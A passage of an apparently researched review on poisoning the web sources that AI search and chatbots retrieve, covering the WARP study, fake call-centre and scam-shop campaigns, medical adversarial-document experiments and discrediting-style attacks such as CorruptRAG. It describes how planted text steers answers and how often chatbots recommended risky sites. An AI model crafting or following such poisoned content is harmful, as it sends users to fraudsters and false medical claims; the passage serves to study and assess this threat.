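WARP mostly tests a different task from the attacks on Natural Questions. There is no single correct answer to which restaurant is best, so an invented restaurant can join the list without displacing anything. The results therefore give little evidence about whether the 13 words could override a fact.

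The commercial agents also differ in their exposure. Such sites accounted for 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports but 0.4% in those of OpenAI's equivalent. The researchers could not test the attack on either agent without publishing false text. Blocking these sites entirely in Co-STORM lowered an automated quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, though the score may not reflect the value of first-hand advice.

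### Fraud and manipulation in 2026

After press coverage of an early version of the WARP paper in June 2026, moderators of several online communities said that people were already planting content to influence AI answers. One of these communities, which discusses medical supplements, changed its moderation. Marketers also openly sell "generative engine optimisation", which means writing web content so that chatbots cite it.

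The clearest cases of fraud involve contact details and shops. In September, Israeli researchers exposed a campaign called Dark Sourcery. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (2026), attackers got fake phone numbers, email addresses and links into AI systems' answers. A day later, Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search were sending people to fake call centres for airlines, travel platforms and banks, including one that posed as Lufthansa's.

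In June, TechSpot's *PSA* reported that Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, had found fake shops in ChatGPT's answers. In November, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reported a larger test by a company called Podqi. Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands and whether the brands had regional websites. Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned the user away.

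Podqi's figures cover what reached the user, but not how the sites got there. Some scammers may have written their pages for chatbots, while others may only have copied a shop's website. The pattern suggests that scarce evidence was a major cause. Smaller brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites were among the most likely to produce a risky answer. If a brand has no shop in a country, there may be no genuine page with a regional address, and so little to contradict a fraudulent one.

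Even a large airline like Lufthansa, which has plenty of genuine pages, can leave a particular question poorly answered. If its site makes a local support number hard to find, a page that states one plainly may be the best match for the search. Without the pages that the chatbots retrieved, we cannot tell whether they chose the fake number over the real one or found only the fake one.

### False medical documents beside true ones

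Medicine is a better field for studying conflicts with trusted evidence. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) used 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about other treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy. Human assessors had already labelled real web documents for each question as helpful or harmful. The researchers added several kinds of false document written by a language model.

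They first gave the reader one document at a time. The table shows how often its answer agreed with the medical consensus when the user asked the question neutrally:

| Document supplied | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 82% | 86% | 86% |
| Helpful web document | 98% | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful web document | 38% | 43% | 70% | 80% |
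| Harmful document, rewritten by a model | 61% | 56% | 86% | 91% |
| False document written from scratch | 4% | 3% | 19% | 31% |

Documents that a model wrote from scratch did by far the most damage, but probably not because of the kind of optimisation used in CorruptRAG or ADMIT. The model received only the question, its description and the wrong position to defend, and nobody tested its drafts against correct evidence. The documents are close to naive poison, except that they address the question directly, which a real web page containing a harmful claim may not do. Rewriting harmful pages with a model made them less damaging, so machine-written text is not more persuasive in itself.

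The reader models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other false health claims. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more carefully on COVID-19 because it attracted so much public misinformation. If so, attacks on obscure remedies would be more likely to succeed than attacks on well-known ones.

Adding one helpful document greatly improved GPT-4.1's accuracy on the general health questions. When it had only a false document written from scratch, it was right 1.7% of the time, even though the user's wording leaned towards the truth. With a helpful document as well, it was right 39% of the time when that document came first and 45% when it came second. With ten excerpts, its accuracy was usually 100% when eight were helpful and two were false, but fell to 4% when two were helpful and eight were false.

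The weighting rule introduced with the discrediting view can be applied to the result with one helpful and one false health document. If every wrong answer came from the false document, the reader gave the helpful one about 60% to 80% as much weight. In the CorruptRAG test with added correct passages, each correct passage had only about a twentieth of the planted passage's weight. The models and questions differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the false health documents lacked whatever makes CorruptRAG effective against a majority of correct passages.

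One further test overstates the threat outside the laboratory because machine-written false documents made up about 77% of its collection, with six for every helpful document. A real medical index would contain far fewer. When a reranker chose the ten best excerpts from this collection, more than nine came from the false documents, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on neutral general health questions fell to 13%.

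The user's wording also affects accuracy. Without any documents, GPT-4.1 answered 89% of neutrally worded general health questions correctly, but only 67% when the wording assumed the wrong answer, for example by attributing a false claim to a doctor. Someone who has already seen the misinformation elsewhere may therefore word a question in a way that helps the attacker.

### Whether real attackers need optimisation

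These cases could mean that the research overstates the importance of optimisation. Crude reversals misled two commercial chatbots when the subject was an invented person, and scam shops appear most often where genuine information is scarce. Landymore notes that a BBC journalist got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. Presumably no existing page contradicted the claim. Fraudsters who can choose their targets have more reason to look for such gaps than to contradict well-supported facts.

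This describes the fraud found so far well, but investigators find some attacks more easily than others. Anyone can check a fake phone number, and its victims complain, but a user who receives a false claim about a treatment may never learn that it was wrong. The lack of a well-documented optimised attack on medical answers is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

The opposing reading is that optimisation matters exactly where trusted evidence exists. The health results support this indirectly, because ordinary false documents had almost no effect once helpful excerpts outnumbered them four to one. An attacker facing that majority would need a stronger attack, and CorruptRAG has succeeded against a majority of correct passages on general knowledge questions. However, even optimised attacks work better where there are gaps in the trusted evidence. ADMIT succeeded far more often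 on claims the fact-checker had been unsure about.

The closest thing to a realistic medical test is the supplement experiment that Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov added after the moderators' reports. They took 460 questions from online communities and simulated a comment that calls a real compound disappointing and recommends an invented one. Such a comment is a very small version of the discrediting strategy. Co-STORM retrieved the comment for 21.5% of the questions and named the invented compound in 10% of its reports, or 46.5% of those where it had retrieved the comment. But the researchers had deliberately chosen compounds with little or no authoritative evidence behind them, so the comment faced little competing evidence.

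The effort involved is unlikely to deter attackers from targeting better-supported answers. Filling in the CorruptRAG template takes hardly more work than writing a plain lie, and marketers already have a commercial reason to learn which wording chatbots favour. Getting the text onto a page that a medical search system treats as reliable is probably the greater obstacle. Testing that would require a disputed treatment, several current guidelines, and a planted passage that describes them as outdated. The reader model would also need to be given the publisher and date of every document.
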